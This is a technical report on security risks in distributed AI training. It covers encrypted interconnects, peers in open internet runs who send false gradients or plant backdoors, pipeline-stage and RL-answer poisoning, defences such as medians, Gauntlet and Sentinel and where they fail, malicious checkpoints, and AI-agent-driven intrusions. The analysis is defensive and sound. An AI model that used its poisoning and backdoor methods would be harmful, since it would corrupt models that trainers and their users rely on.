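VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A group of workers that needs tensor parallelism could then fit inside one protected rack. VentureBeat gives no figure for the slowdown, and NVIDIA's earlier claim of "nearly identical" performance on Blackwell is a reason to wait for measurements.

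### Between one machine and the next

All of these tests ran inside a single machine, and a large run needs thousands. Traffic between machines takes a different route, so there is little reason to assume that the 21% loss from full fine-tuning on the B300s would carry over. If it did, a 54-day run would last about 68 days.

Lee and colleagues explain that gradients leaving a protected node must pass through the CPU's protected environment, where encryption becomes the main bottleneck. They cite an NVIDIA figure of 4 GB a second for encryption. At that rate, encrypting the 28 GB that each worker sends in the earlier eight-worker example would take 7 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds to transmit it. Verma and Drean measured up to 15 GB a second between CPU and GPU on the B300, which would reduce the 7 seconds to about 1.9 seconds. Both times are too long for a step with half a second of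 computation.

The planned solution is to let devices encrypt data in hardware at their edge, under the TDISP standard, so that a GPU and a network card can exchange it without the detour. Verma and Drean write that this still needs support in Linux and elsewhere. Ultra Ethernet's designers intend their security layer to work with TDISP. Until TDISP and that layer are in use, an operator can protect the inside of a node from its owner with a moderate loss of speed, or protect the network between nodes from eavesdroppers, but will struggle to do both at full speed.

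Customers who only want protection from eavesdroppers can already encrypt the traffic between machines in a training job on SageMaker AI, AWS's managed training service. The option is off by default and requires the network ports that IPsec uses. AWS recommends it to healthcare customers in particular, but warns that it can lengthen training, especially for deep learning, and so increase the cost. The effect depends on how much the machines communicate, and AWS expects no change for many simpler methods, such as the decision trees of XGBoost. AWS gives no figures for the slowdown, so a customer training a language model has to run the job with and without encryption to measure the added cost.

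Encrypting traffic in the switch instead of on each machine is attractive because one device could protect many. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) tried this for RDMA on a programmable Tofino switch. The switch has no AES circuits, so they replaced the cipher's arithmetic with lookup tables and sent each packet through the switch ten times for every 16 bytes of data.

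With 128 bytes of data per packet, which already takes 80 passes, the switch reached 1.9 gigabits a second, compared with 37.2 for the same cards without encryption. With 256 bytes, the switch lost 18% of packets even at very low speed, and the program for 384 bytes did not compile. A 4-kilobyte packet of gradients would need 2,560 passes.

The prototype's security is also weak. It uses AES in a mode that always turns the same 16 bytes into the same encrypted bytes, so an eavesdropper can see when data repeats. It does not detect altered packets, and the cable from each machine to the switch remains unencrypted. Bångsbo and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and show that RDMA encryption on such a switch is possible, but their claim that it is "viable for production use" does not hold for training. Intel has also been phasing out the Tofino.

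Encryption in the network card avoids most of these problems but prevents switches from adding gradients, as on Blackwell. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) offers a way to keep both encryption and addition in the switches by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

The principle is easiest to see with whole numbers below 100. One worker holds 5 and adds a secret 20, and another holds 7 and adds a secret 31. The switch receives 25 and 38 and adds them to get 63. The workers know that the secrets total 51, so they subtract 51 and get the correct sum, 12, without revealing it to the switch. Such a scheme is much harder to build for real gradients, which are fractions with a huge range of sizes. HEAR supports both whole numbers and fractions and needs little or no new hardware.

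Chrapek and colleagues report "minimal overhead" for HEAR, but they designed it for scientific programs that communicate through MPI. A training run using NCCL would need its own version and its own tests. Encryption that lets a switch add to an encrypted number also lets an attacker do so, and the workers would decrypt the altered sum without noticing. A cluster facing active attackers would need a separate integrity check.

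### The cryptographic discoveries of autumn 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which US standards officials chose for their resistance to future quantum computers.

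The most likely target is public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key or verify a signature. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curves. Separately, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone used Claude and about 2,000 H100s to break an 896-bit RSA key, although keys in ordinary use have at least 2,048 bits and are far harder to break.

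Gradients and weights are encrypted in transit with AES, a different kind of cipher. None of these accounts names AES as the weak algorithm, but the companies have not said what is affected, so it remains unclear whether AES is affected.

The key exchange is a more definite concern. IPsec normally begins with a public-key exchange, often based on elliptic curves. An eavesdropper who recorded that exchange and later broke it could obtain the AES key and decrypt the recorded traffic. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Recording a whole training run would take enormous storage, but recording the 16 GB from one late step would not. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, but patient records in a fine-tuning job could stay sensitive for decades.

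Systems that start from a shared secret are less exposed. NCCL's encryption option and Ultra Ethernet's domains both depend on a symmetric key that an operator distributes in advance, and breaking elliptic-curve cryptography does not in itself reveal that key. Distribution is the weak point, because if a management service sent the key over an ordinary TLS connection, someone who recorded that connection might recover it.

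Trusted execution environments may be the most vulnerable to forged signatures. Before customers send data to one, they check that it is genuine by verifying a digital signature made with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Today these are usually elliptic-curve signatures. A cloud company that could forge one could present an ordinary machine as a protected one and read everything the customer sent to it, without breaking AES.

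Making key exchange quantum-resistant adds little overhead by the standards of training. ML-KEM, the main post-quantum replacement, adds about two kilobytes when a connection opens and nothing to the gradients afterwards. Anthropic's researchers published a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM on 30 November, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that operators of US national security systems already faced a 1 January deadline for the change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Signing keys inside GPUs will probably take longer, because a software update cannot replace them if the chip supports only the old kind.

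## Training across the internet with peers who may cheat

Some projects train language models on machines that belong to strangers, who connect over the internet and can join or leave at any time. These participants, or peers, are legitimate members of the training run, so encryption and authentication don't stop them from sending false numbers. The project therefore has to check the numbers they send.

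### Sending less data, less often

An internet connection is far too slow for ordinary data-parallel training. In the earlier example with an 8-billion-weight model, each of eight workers sent 28 GB per step. At 200 megabits a second, sending that much would take about 19 minutes instead of 0.56 seconds.

One solution is for each peer to train alone for a while. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which every peer kept a full copy of the model and trained it for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, before exchanging anything. The peer then computed an update, the difference between its weights before and after those steps. It sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in the update, each rounded to two bits, with another 12 bits to record its position. This made the update about 146 times smaller, or 2 GB instead of 288 GB. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized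 training over the internet scale*, peers usually store the difference between what they computed and what they sent, and include it in later updates.

The resulting model has 72 billion weights, was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and appears to be the largest that an open-membership run has produced. At least 70 peers contributed in total, with at most 20 in any round. The project expected each peer to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, so few people could have taken part from home. The model does about as well on standard tests as Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2 70B. Two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), admitted only approved participants.

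Peers with smaller machines can divide the model between them by pipeline parallelism. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that they trained a model with 8.6 billion weights this way over 40 days, on 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer GPUs. Each contributor held one of the model's seven stages, so activations and their gradients, compressed about a hundredfold, crossed the internet for every training example. Workers in the same stage applied their own weight gradients without sharing them. Every 20 steps, they averaged a different 5% of their weights, covering the whole stage every 400 steps.

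The run was less open than its description as "permissionless" suggests. Pluralis Research, the company behind it, ran the first and last stages, and only its machines computed the averages. No contributor had the complete model, but the company's machines held copies of every stage.

### What a signed credential proves

Agora checks identities more thoroughly than NCCL's shared-key option. A central service tests each new machine's hardware and connection, checks that its software is an unmodified copy, and then issues a short-lived signed credential. When two peers connect, each verifies the other's credential and makes the other prove that it holds the matching private key, so an outsider can't get in by copying a credential. The company can remove a peer by refusing to renew its credential.

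The credential shows who sent a message but not how the sender computed its contents. People who control their own machines may be able to change the software after the check. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the company cannot inspect a contributor's machine to confirm that it is doing the work. Encryption protects a false gradient in transit just as it protects a real one, and a data-only message format accepts the false gradient as valid data.

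Peers may cheat without wanting to damage the model. Covenant-72B rewarded its peers through Bittensor, a blockchain network, so a peer could try to earn the reward by copying someone else's update. Others might want to ruin the run or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

### Four workers and one weight

Suppose four workers each send a gradient for the same weight. Three are honest and send 2, 3 and 4. The fourth wants the average to be some number T, so it sends

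4 × T − (2 + 3 + 4)

If three honest workers send values that total 9, an attacker can make the average of all four values 1,000 by sending 3,991. Adding honest workers doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can always send a larger number. The attacker needs to know the honest workers' total to hit an exact average, but it can ruin the model without knowing that total.

The median is the middle number after sorting, or the midpoint of the middle two when there is an even number of contributions.

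| Numbers sent | Who is dishonest | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 3 | Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 3,991 | One worker | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 2, 3, 4, −3,991 | One worker | −995.5 | 2.5 |
| 2, 3, 1,997, 1,997 | Two workers | 999.75 | 1,000 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | Nobody | 2 | 0 |

With the median, one attacker can only move the result between 2.5 and 3.5. Two attackers out of four can set it to anything, because they control one of the middle two numbers. The last row shows that the median can also discard an honest contribution, for example when only one worker's text includes a rare language and that worker's gradient looks nothing like the others'.

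Even a single attacker can push the result half a point in the same direction at every step, for billions of weights at once. The honest gradients may pull the model back, but this isn't guaranteed.

A median also requires access to each worker's contribution. In a ring all-reduce, workers pass on running totals, so nobody receives the separate contributions. Covenant-72B's peers instead uploaded their updates to online storage, and the others downloaded each one separately. This is practical when updates are small and peers exchange them only about three times an hour.

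To keep one huge update from dominating the average, Covenant-72B scaled each peer's whole update relative to the median size rather than taking a median of the numbers. In the four-worker example, capping every contribution at the median size of 3.5 would also trim the honest 4 to 3.5, and the attacker could move the average no lower than 1.25 and no higher than 3.

### Testing an update by applying it

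Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to check whether peers' updates are useful, which limiting their size doesn't show. A validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. The validator tests only some of the peers each round and keeps a long-term ranking. It also assigns training data to each peer. If the update helps more on random text than on the peer's assigned text, the peer probably didn't do its own work and gets a negative score.

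*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), an earlier test of Gauntlet, trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds, combining the 15 highest-scoring updates in each round. In separate simulations, it tested whether peers score higher when they train on more data and lower when their models have drifted from the shared one. These are good tests for lazy or outdated peers, but they provide less evidence about deliberate saboteurs.

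Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active peers and used updates from an average of 16.9 of them. The difference doesn't measure how many peers cheated, because the run accepted at most 20 updates per round and also rejected faulty ones.

A backdoor could pass the validator's test, since it changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger appears and need not harm predictions on ordinary text. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) shows how such a backdoor spreads when organizations fine-tune a model together. Each organization exchanges a small set of added weights with its neighbours and combines theirs with its own. A single poisoned node caused its neighbours' models to refuse prompts containing a trigger, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example. The attack succeeded 48% to 63% of the time. With the paper's defence,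 CHORUS, each node screens its neighbours' weights before combining them. This reduced the success rate to at most 2.2%, and the nodes didn't need to know the trigger.

dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a later project on the same part of the Bittensor network as Covenant-72B, came from a contest instead of combined updates. Participants trained rival versions of the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only after showing a reliable improvement in predicting text. Because the contest doesn't average gradients from participants, they can't corrupt the model by submitting false ones, but a backdoored model that predicts ordinary text slightly better could still win.

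### Checking messages between pipeline stages

Medians are of little use for the activations passed between pipeline stages, because workers process different text and should get different results. Running every batch on two machines would expose false results, but it would use up half the computing power.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel*, propose comparing each message with recent history. All traffic between stages passes through trusted verifier nodes, which keep a moving average of the activations:

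new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × mean of the latest activations

They do the same for the gradients that return through the pipeline, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A verifier measures how far each message is from the average in four ways, such as the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and flags it if any distance is outside the normal range. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one, and clears a violation after 100 clean steps. When it flags a message, it alerts the verifiers further along so they don't penalize honest workers for passing on errors.

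The threat model favors the defenders. It assumes that the verifiers and the first and last stages are honest, that fewer than half the workers in any stage are malicious, and that nobody attacks during the 1,000-step warm-up. The attackers try to spoil training by sending constants, random numbers, old results, flipped signs or subtle noise.

In the tests below, three out of every eight workers (37.5%) in the attacked stages were malicious, and they used a mixture of attacks. Loss is the model's prediction error on text it didn't train on, so lower is better.

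| Model and training text | Workers | Attackers caught | Share of flagged workers who were honest | Final loss under attack | Loss with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, C4 | 128 | 92.3% | 16.3% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| 0.6 billion, FineWeb | 128 | 92.3% | 18.2% | 3.827 | 3.840 |
| 0.6 billion, OpenWebText | 128 | 87.2% | 8.1% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| 4 billion, FineWeb (activation attacks only) | 176 | 68.6% | 5.1% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

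The percentages for C4 correspond to catching 36 of 39 attackers and wrongly flagging seven honest workers. In a separate test with 25% malicious workers and no Sentinel, attackers who sent zeros as activations raised the loss to 11.761, about what a model would get by guessing at random from its vocabulary. With Sentinel, the loss was 3.809.

The history makes a large difference. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared delayed activations only with the current average, 77% of the flagged workers were honest and the loss rose to 6.248. Even the full method, which caught every attacker when tested against the same attack on a model with 1.2 billion weights, made many false accusations: five out of eight workers it flagged were honest. These errors matter because an honest peer can lose its place, and perhaps its pay.

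Sentinel also caught none of the attackers who flipped the signs of gradients, so they stayed in the run. One attack it missed left the loss at 3.990 instead of 3.819, which means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks Sentinel misses do little harm. That is true compared with a loss of 11.761, but a 16% drop is substantial for a project that pays for every hour of training.

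Attackers who coordinate are harder to detect. The method worked when up to 60% of them attacked together, but false alarms rose sharply beyond that. It caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew how it worked and tried to shift the average gradually.

The requirement for an honest majority in every stage is harder to meet than it sounds. The tests put the same number of attackers in each attacked stage, but random assignment would not. If a quarter of 128 workers were malicious and the operator divided them at random among 16 stages of eight, the chance that attackers made up at least half of some stage would be over 80%. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers, b, a run can safely contain:

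b ≤ d × p / 2 − p × √(d × ln(p/ε) / 2)

Here d is the number of workers per stage, p is the number of stages and ε is the accepted risk that some stage lacks an honest majority. With 100 workers in each of 16 stages and a 5% risk, the run can include up to 528 attackers among its 1,600 workers, or 33%. With eight workers per stage, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

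All of these attacks try to make the model worse. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) instead considers a peer that wants to plant a backdoor but holds only one middle stage, where it sees neither the prompts nor the model's answers. The peer trains a backdoored copy of the model in advance and uses it to alter its own stage repeatedly during fine-tuning. There appears to be no public test of Sentinel against this attack. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that Sentinel would catch it. In that study, one authenticated worker running part of a finished model could do serious harm while staying within the small numerical differences that checks have to tolerate.

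### Correct answers with something added

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections because peers can exchange text instead of gradients. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a version in which several peers write answers to maths or coding questions and share them. Each peer then scores all the answers with an automatic check and trains its own model on them.

An answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of a question's 12 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a signal of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The signal applies to every word in the answer, so if an attacker supplies a correct answer with an irrelevant phrase in the middle, the honest models learn the phrase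 along with the mathematics.

The main experiments used four models with about 1.5 billion weights each, and an attacker controlled one of them. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion weights.

| What the attacker added | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
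| A false equation, 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Models unlearned it after about 50 rounds |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

Blagoev and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 100% within 50 rounds. When each peer chose its own questions, a smaller share of malicious peers was often enough, because the attacker wrote every answer to its questions. When all peers answered the same questions, the attack failed if the share of malicious peers was very low. Hiding the correct answers from peers did not help in the two attacks tested, because the attackers generated several answers and used the most common result.

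The token check tests whether each word, or piece of a word, is among the 50 that the receiving peer's model ranks as most likely at that point. It requires every peer to have the same model. It missed the false equation, probably because the model already rated 5 as a plausible continuation.

The other defence uses a separate language model with 14 billion weights to judge each answer. This judge accepted fewer than 4% of poisoned answers in a test of two of the attacks, but it also rejected about a quarter of good ones. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted 37% of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who tailor their answers to pass the judge.

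Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the model itself. An attacker who doubles the length of a model's answers roughly doubles the compute needed to produce them. A length limit would contain this attack, but the right limit depends on the task, and a strict one would also cut off legitimate answers to hard questions.

### A compromised worker in a private cluster

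The averaging problem also applies to a company's own cluster, where NCCL adds up whatever the workers send. Many training programs limit the size of the combined gradient, which prevents a sudden jump in the model's weights. But if one worker's false numbers dominate the total, the model still moves in the direction that worker chose, only more slowly.

An intruder who controls a middle pipeline stage could try the same backdoor as a dishonest peer. One who takes over an inference engine, as the flaws in vLLM and SGLang might allow, could make it write poisoned answers. The company has better ways to check, because its engines normally run the same model and it can repeat a sample of the work on another machine. An exact comparison requires software that gives identical results every time, which Blagoev and colleagues leave for future work.

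A high proportion of attackers is more plausible in an open run, where a stranger can join under many identities, so 37.5% is a reasonable proportion to test. In a private cluster, an intruder is more likely to control either a few machines or, after an attack like those on Ray, all of them. A median or Sentinel could help against a few bad workers but is useless without an honest majority. Copying other peers' work for a reward is also specific to open projects that pay participants.

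A private operator can also run the verifiers on separate machines and inspect a suspect node instead of banning its owner, so false alarms do less harm. But Covenant-72B's peers had about 20 minutes between exchanges, whereas a private cluster may take a step and send 50 GB from each worker every second. Verifiers would have to keep up with that traffic or check only a sample of it, and Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that some attacks can do their damage within a few steps, before a random check finds them.

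## How the risks of a cluster differ from those of a single machine

Much machine-learning work happens on a single computer, which has no peers that could send it false gradients. If that computer accepts no outside connections, an attacker usually has to persuade its user to download a malicious file. The same files can harm a cluster, which can also be attacked through the network that connects its machines.

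### Four ways into a single machine

The best-documented route is a model file. Anyone can publish a model on a hub such as Hugging Face, and a checkpoint stored as a pickle can run code while it loads. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but in early 2025 researchers found some in two models that it had not flagged as unsafe. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, two scanners found nothing wrong and a third apparently did not recognize the file as a pickle. The model the researchers examined looked more like a test of the method than a real attack.

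*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a more general weakness in these scanners, which look mainly for particular libraries and function calls and do not analyse what the code does. They can therefore miss disguised code and flag harmless files. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, propose a machine-learning detector instead. Users who can get the same model in the safetensors format have less need for either type of tool. But some models also come with Python code in a separate file, which safetensors does not protect against. The loading program runs this code if the user sets an option to trust it.

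A dataset distributed as a pickle file or with a loading script can run code. A plain data format prevents this, but even a plain text file can contain poisoned examples that train a backdoor into the model.

Installing a Python package can run its author's code before anyone uses the package. A training program may depend on hundreds of packages, only a few of which its developer chose directly. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* notes that malware campaigns have already hit major open-source packages, so even a well-known package may be unsafe.

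People often share examples as notebooks, which are documents that mix text with code, and many run a stranger's notebook without reading all of it. The program that opens notebooks, usually Jupyter, is also a web server that runs whatever code its user sends, much like Ray's dashboard. By default, Jupyter requires a token and accepts connections only from the same machine, so strangers can normally gain access only if somebody has changed those settings.

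### A checkpoint that got past the restricted reader

In January 2026 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2026-24747, the previously mentioned flaw in their restricted pickle reader. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) credits Ji'an Zhou and describes two missing checks. The pickle reader let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries, Python's lookup tables, to other kinds of object, which could corrupt memory. It also did not check that the number of values a file declared matched the data it contained. An attacker who can corrupt memory in a controlled way may be able to run code.

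SGLang's SafeUnpickler failed because its list of forbidden functions was incomplete. The attack on PyTorch used a fault in the code that carries out the pickle's instructions, so even a perfect list of permitted types would not have stopped it. Safetensors files contain no instructions, so they cannot call forbidden functions, but a program that reads them still has to check the declared sizes.

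There is no public sign that anyone has attacked users this way. Three days after publication, CISA recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, though a successful one would give them full control of the program. On 21 October, a widely used forecasting model estimated about a 0.8% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days (GCVE, 2026).

PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but in June 2026 Debian's page *CVE-2026-24747* still listed its packages of PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable. Someone who installed PyTorch from Debian would have remained exposed even after applying every Debian update.

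### What one click adds to a severity score

A severity vector is the list of answers used to calculate a severity score. MITRE's entry (2026) gives the vector for the checkpoint flaw, and OpenCVE preserves the vector that Huntr first gave CVE-2024-5480, the remote-call report that Huntr later withdrew.

| Question | Checkpoint flaw | Remote-call report |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Across a network | Across a network |
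| How difficult is the attack? | Easy | Easy |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | None |
| Does a user have to do something? | Yes, load the file | No |
| Does the harm extend beyond the system responsible for the flaw? | No | Yes |
| How badly do secrecy, accuracy and availability suffer? | High for all three | High for all three |
| Score | 8.8 | 10.0 |

The scoring formula shows how much each difference matters. It first measures how easy the attack is by multiplying a constant by one factor per answer:

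8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u

The three numbers after the constant stand for network access, an easy attack and no privileges. The last factor, u, is 0.62 if a user has to act and 0.85 if not. The result is 2.84 for the checkpoint flaw and would be 3.89 if no user had to act. High harm of all three kinds adds 5.87, so the totals are 8.71 and 9.76, which the rules round up to 8.8 and 9.8.

This also explains why so many of the pickle flaws in vLLM, SGLang and LMCache score 9.8, the usual score when a stranger can send a message and take over the program that reads it. The remote-call report scores 10 because its answer about wider harm raises the total to 10.7, which the formula caps at 10.

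Requiring a user to act lowers the CVSS severity score by exactly one point in this comparison, though the practical difference varies a good deal. An attacker who publishes a hostile checkpoint has to wait for somebody to load it, whereas one who finds an open port can attack immediately. A firewall can block the port but not the download. Both attacks are labelled "network" in CVSS, so an operator can't use that label to decide which ports to close.

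The vectors also leave out the number of machines at risk. They record wider harm only as yes or no, so an attack that spreads to one more machine scores the same as one that spreads to a thousand.

### The two settings side by side

| | Single machine | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it | Authors of downloaded files and packages; neighbours on the network if a service is listening | The same people, other tenants, every node in the job, and outsiders who find an open port |
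| What it trusts | Its user and whatever the user installs | The same things on every node, plus messages from peers |
| How far an intrusion spreads | That machine, and any accounts whose passwords it holds | Potentially every node and the shared storage |
| What an intruder can steal or alter | Local files, passwords and usually a small model | Full weights, checkpoints, training data, gradients in transit and far more computing power |
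| How a fault shows | A crash or strange results on one machine | One stopped worker halts the run; one false gradient spoils every copy of the model |
| How to patch it | Update the software and restart | Rebuild the shared software, stop the job and restart all the nodes together |

The division between clusters and single machines is less clear than the table suggests, because a single machine that runs cluster software can have some of a cluster's weaknesses without having a cluster's staff. vLLM can open a port meant for cluster traffic even when it runs on one machine, and a hostile web page could reach Ray on a developer's laptop.

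### 128 nodes that trust each other

Suppose a cluster has 128 nodes and each accepts instructions from all the others. The number of pairs that trust each other is

128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128

Suppose also that each node has a 0.1% chance per year of being broken into from outside. That figure is only for illustration, since nobody has published a reliable one. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

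1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.12

or 12% a year. The number of pairs does not affect this result, but it does affect what happens afterwards. An intruder on any node can go straight to the other 127, so every node now has a 12% chance of ending up in an intruder's hands, even though no machine has become easier to break into.

If each node in a 128-node cluster has an independent 0.1% chance of being broken into each year, and the nodes don't trust each other, intruders take an average of 0.128 nodes a year. If the nodes fully trust each other, so that one break-in compromises them all, the average is 15.4, about 120 times as many. Doubling the cluster to 256 nodes raises the yearly chance of at least one break-in to about 23% and the average loss under full trust to about 58 nodes. That loss is nearly four times as large, in line with the growth in the number of pairs of nodes, which rises to 32,640.

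It is fair to assume full trust between nodes in Ray without further protection, as the ShadowRay attacks showed. That assumption is too pessimistic for a job whose nodes exchange only plain numbers through NCCL. An intruder on one of those nodes would need something more to run code on the others, such as a login key that works on all of them. Many clusters probably have such a key.

### When every node runs the same image

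The calculation assumed that break-ins on different nodes are independent. But operators usually start every node from the same container image, which holds PyTorch, NCCL and the other software a job needs. If that image contains a malicious package, all 128 nodes have it.

If the shared software image were the only source of risk, there would be a 0.1% chance per year of losing all 128 nodes and no chance of losing just one. If half of each node's risk came from the image and half from separate causes, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 6%, compared with 12% if all the risk came from separate causes. Shared software makes break-ins rarer in this calculation, but a break-in through the image compromises every node at once.

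In a cluster whose nodes fully trust each other, a malicious package installed on every node does little more damage than a break-in on one, which is already enough to compromise everything. The package matters more to operators who have worked to isolate their nodes. Firewalls between nodes can't contain it because it is already on all of them, and taking the median of the workers' gradients no longer protects training because that method requires most workers to be honest.

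The 0.1% would probably change too. An attacker who corrupts a popular image reaches every organization that uses it, which justifies much more effort than breaking into one node.

Images can also make it harder to tell whether a node has a fix. For the checkpoint flaw, Red Hat's contribution to the MITRE entry lists eight images for its OpenShift AI platform and gives a repaired build for one, a vLLM image. The build number appears to be a timestamp, which would date the repair to 29 May 2026, four months after the disclosure. The entry marks the other seven as unaffected, but the names of three suggest that they contain PyTorch 2.4, 2.5 or 2.8, all older than the fixed version. Red Hat may have repaired those copies separately or decided that the flaw does not matter in them. The entry gives no reason, so an operator would have to ask Red Hat.

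### Where a cluster has the advantage

A malicious checkpoint works in much the same way on a laptop and on a cluster node, but a pretraining cluster may load fewer of them. A large pretraining run usually starts from random weights and then loads only checkpoints it saved itself, while a student at home might try ten models from strangers in a week. Fine-tuning clusters don't have this advantage, because every job starts with a model from somewhere else.

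Nobody reads email or browses the web on a training node, which removes two common ways of breaking into an ordinary computer. A well-run cluster also has its own network and staff who watch the logs and can rebuild a node within minutes. Someone training on a single workstation often has to handle all of this alone, and probably doesn't.

US patching rules are now somewhat more lenient for systems on private networks. According to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, the directive CISA issued in June 2026 sets deadlines by four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. CyberScoop reports that a flaw meeting all four requires a fix within three days and a search for signs of a break-in. On an isolated cluster,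 the checkpoint flaw would meet only the criterion on control, going by CISA's January assessment.

This ranking is sensible for threats from outside attackers, but it works less well once an intruder is inside, because flaws that looked minor from the internet are then within reach. FedRAMP has told cloud companies to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026, so the ranking will also influence how quickly some GPU rental companies fix flaws.

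### Controls that only a cluster needs

Using safe file formats, keeping the list of installed packages short and applying updates promptly help protect any machine. A cluster also needs controls on what its nodes accept from one another.

Separating jobs is probably the most effective measure. If the 128 nodes ran four jobs of 32 nodes each, and no job could send packets to another, the number of pairs of nodes that trust each other would fall from 8,128 to 1,984. The chance of at least one break-in would still be 12%, but an intruder could reach only 32 nodes. Each node's risk would fall from 12% to about 3%, and the average loss would fall from 15.4 nodes a year to 4.

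A single large run cannot be divided this way because its workers have to exchange gradients, so the operator has to rely on data-only message formats and checks for false gradients. The formats should come first, since a worker that can run code on its peers may be able to switch off the checks.

A cluster also needs a way to decide which machines may join a run. If all the nodes share one secret, like Ray's token or NCCL's shared key, and someone steals it from any of them, the operator has to replace it on all 128. Separate credentials, like Agora's, avoid this but take more work to manage, which may not be worthwhile for a job that lasts an afternoon.

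### Less time to patch

Since September 2026, attackers have used AI agents much more. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

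Most of the attention has gone to ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to carry out the stages of an attack, from finding targets to copying data. The FBI dates its criminal use to August, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026). The FBI also says ARTEX greatly reduces the time needed to chain techniques together, according to *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (ABC News, 2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October. Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks (both reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, Skinner, 2026).

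The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks noisy and so fairly easy to detect, at least for now. This is less reassuring for a cluster than for an ordinary company, because the NCSC's examples of what an agent can find in minutes were a forgotten key and an unprotected API (the interface through which programs send requests to a service), and many clusters leave numerous interfaces unprotected by design. Criminals were already interested in AI systems before the autumn. In August, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) described intruders who harvested passwords and mined cryptocurrency on exposed AI systems.

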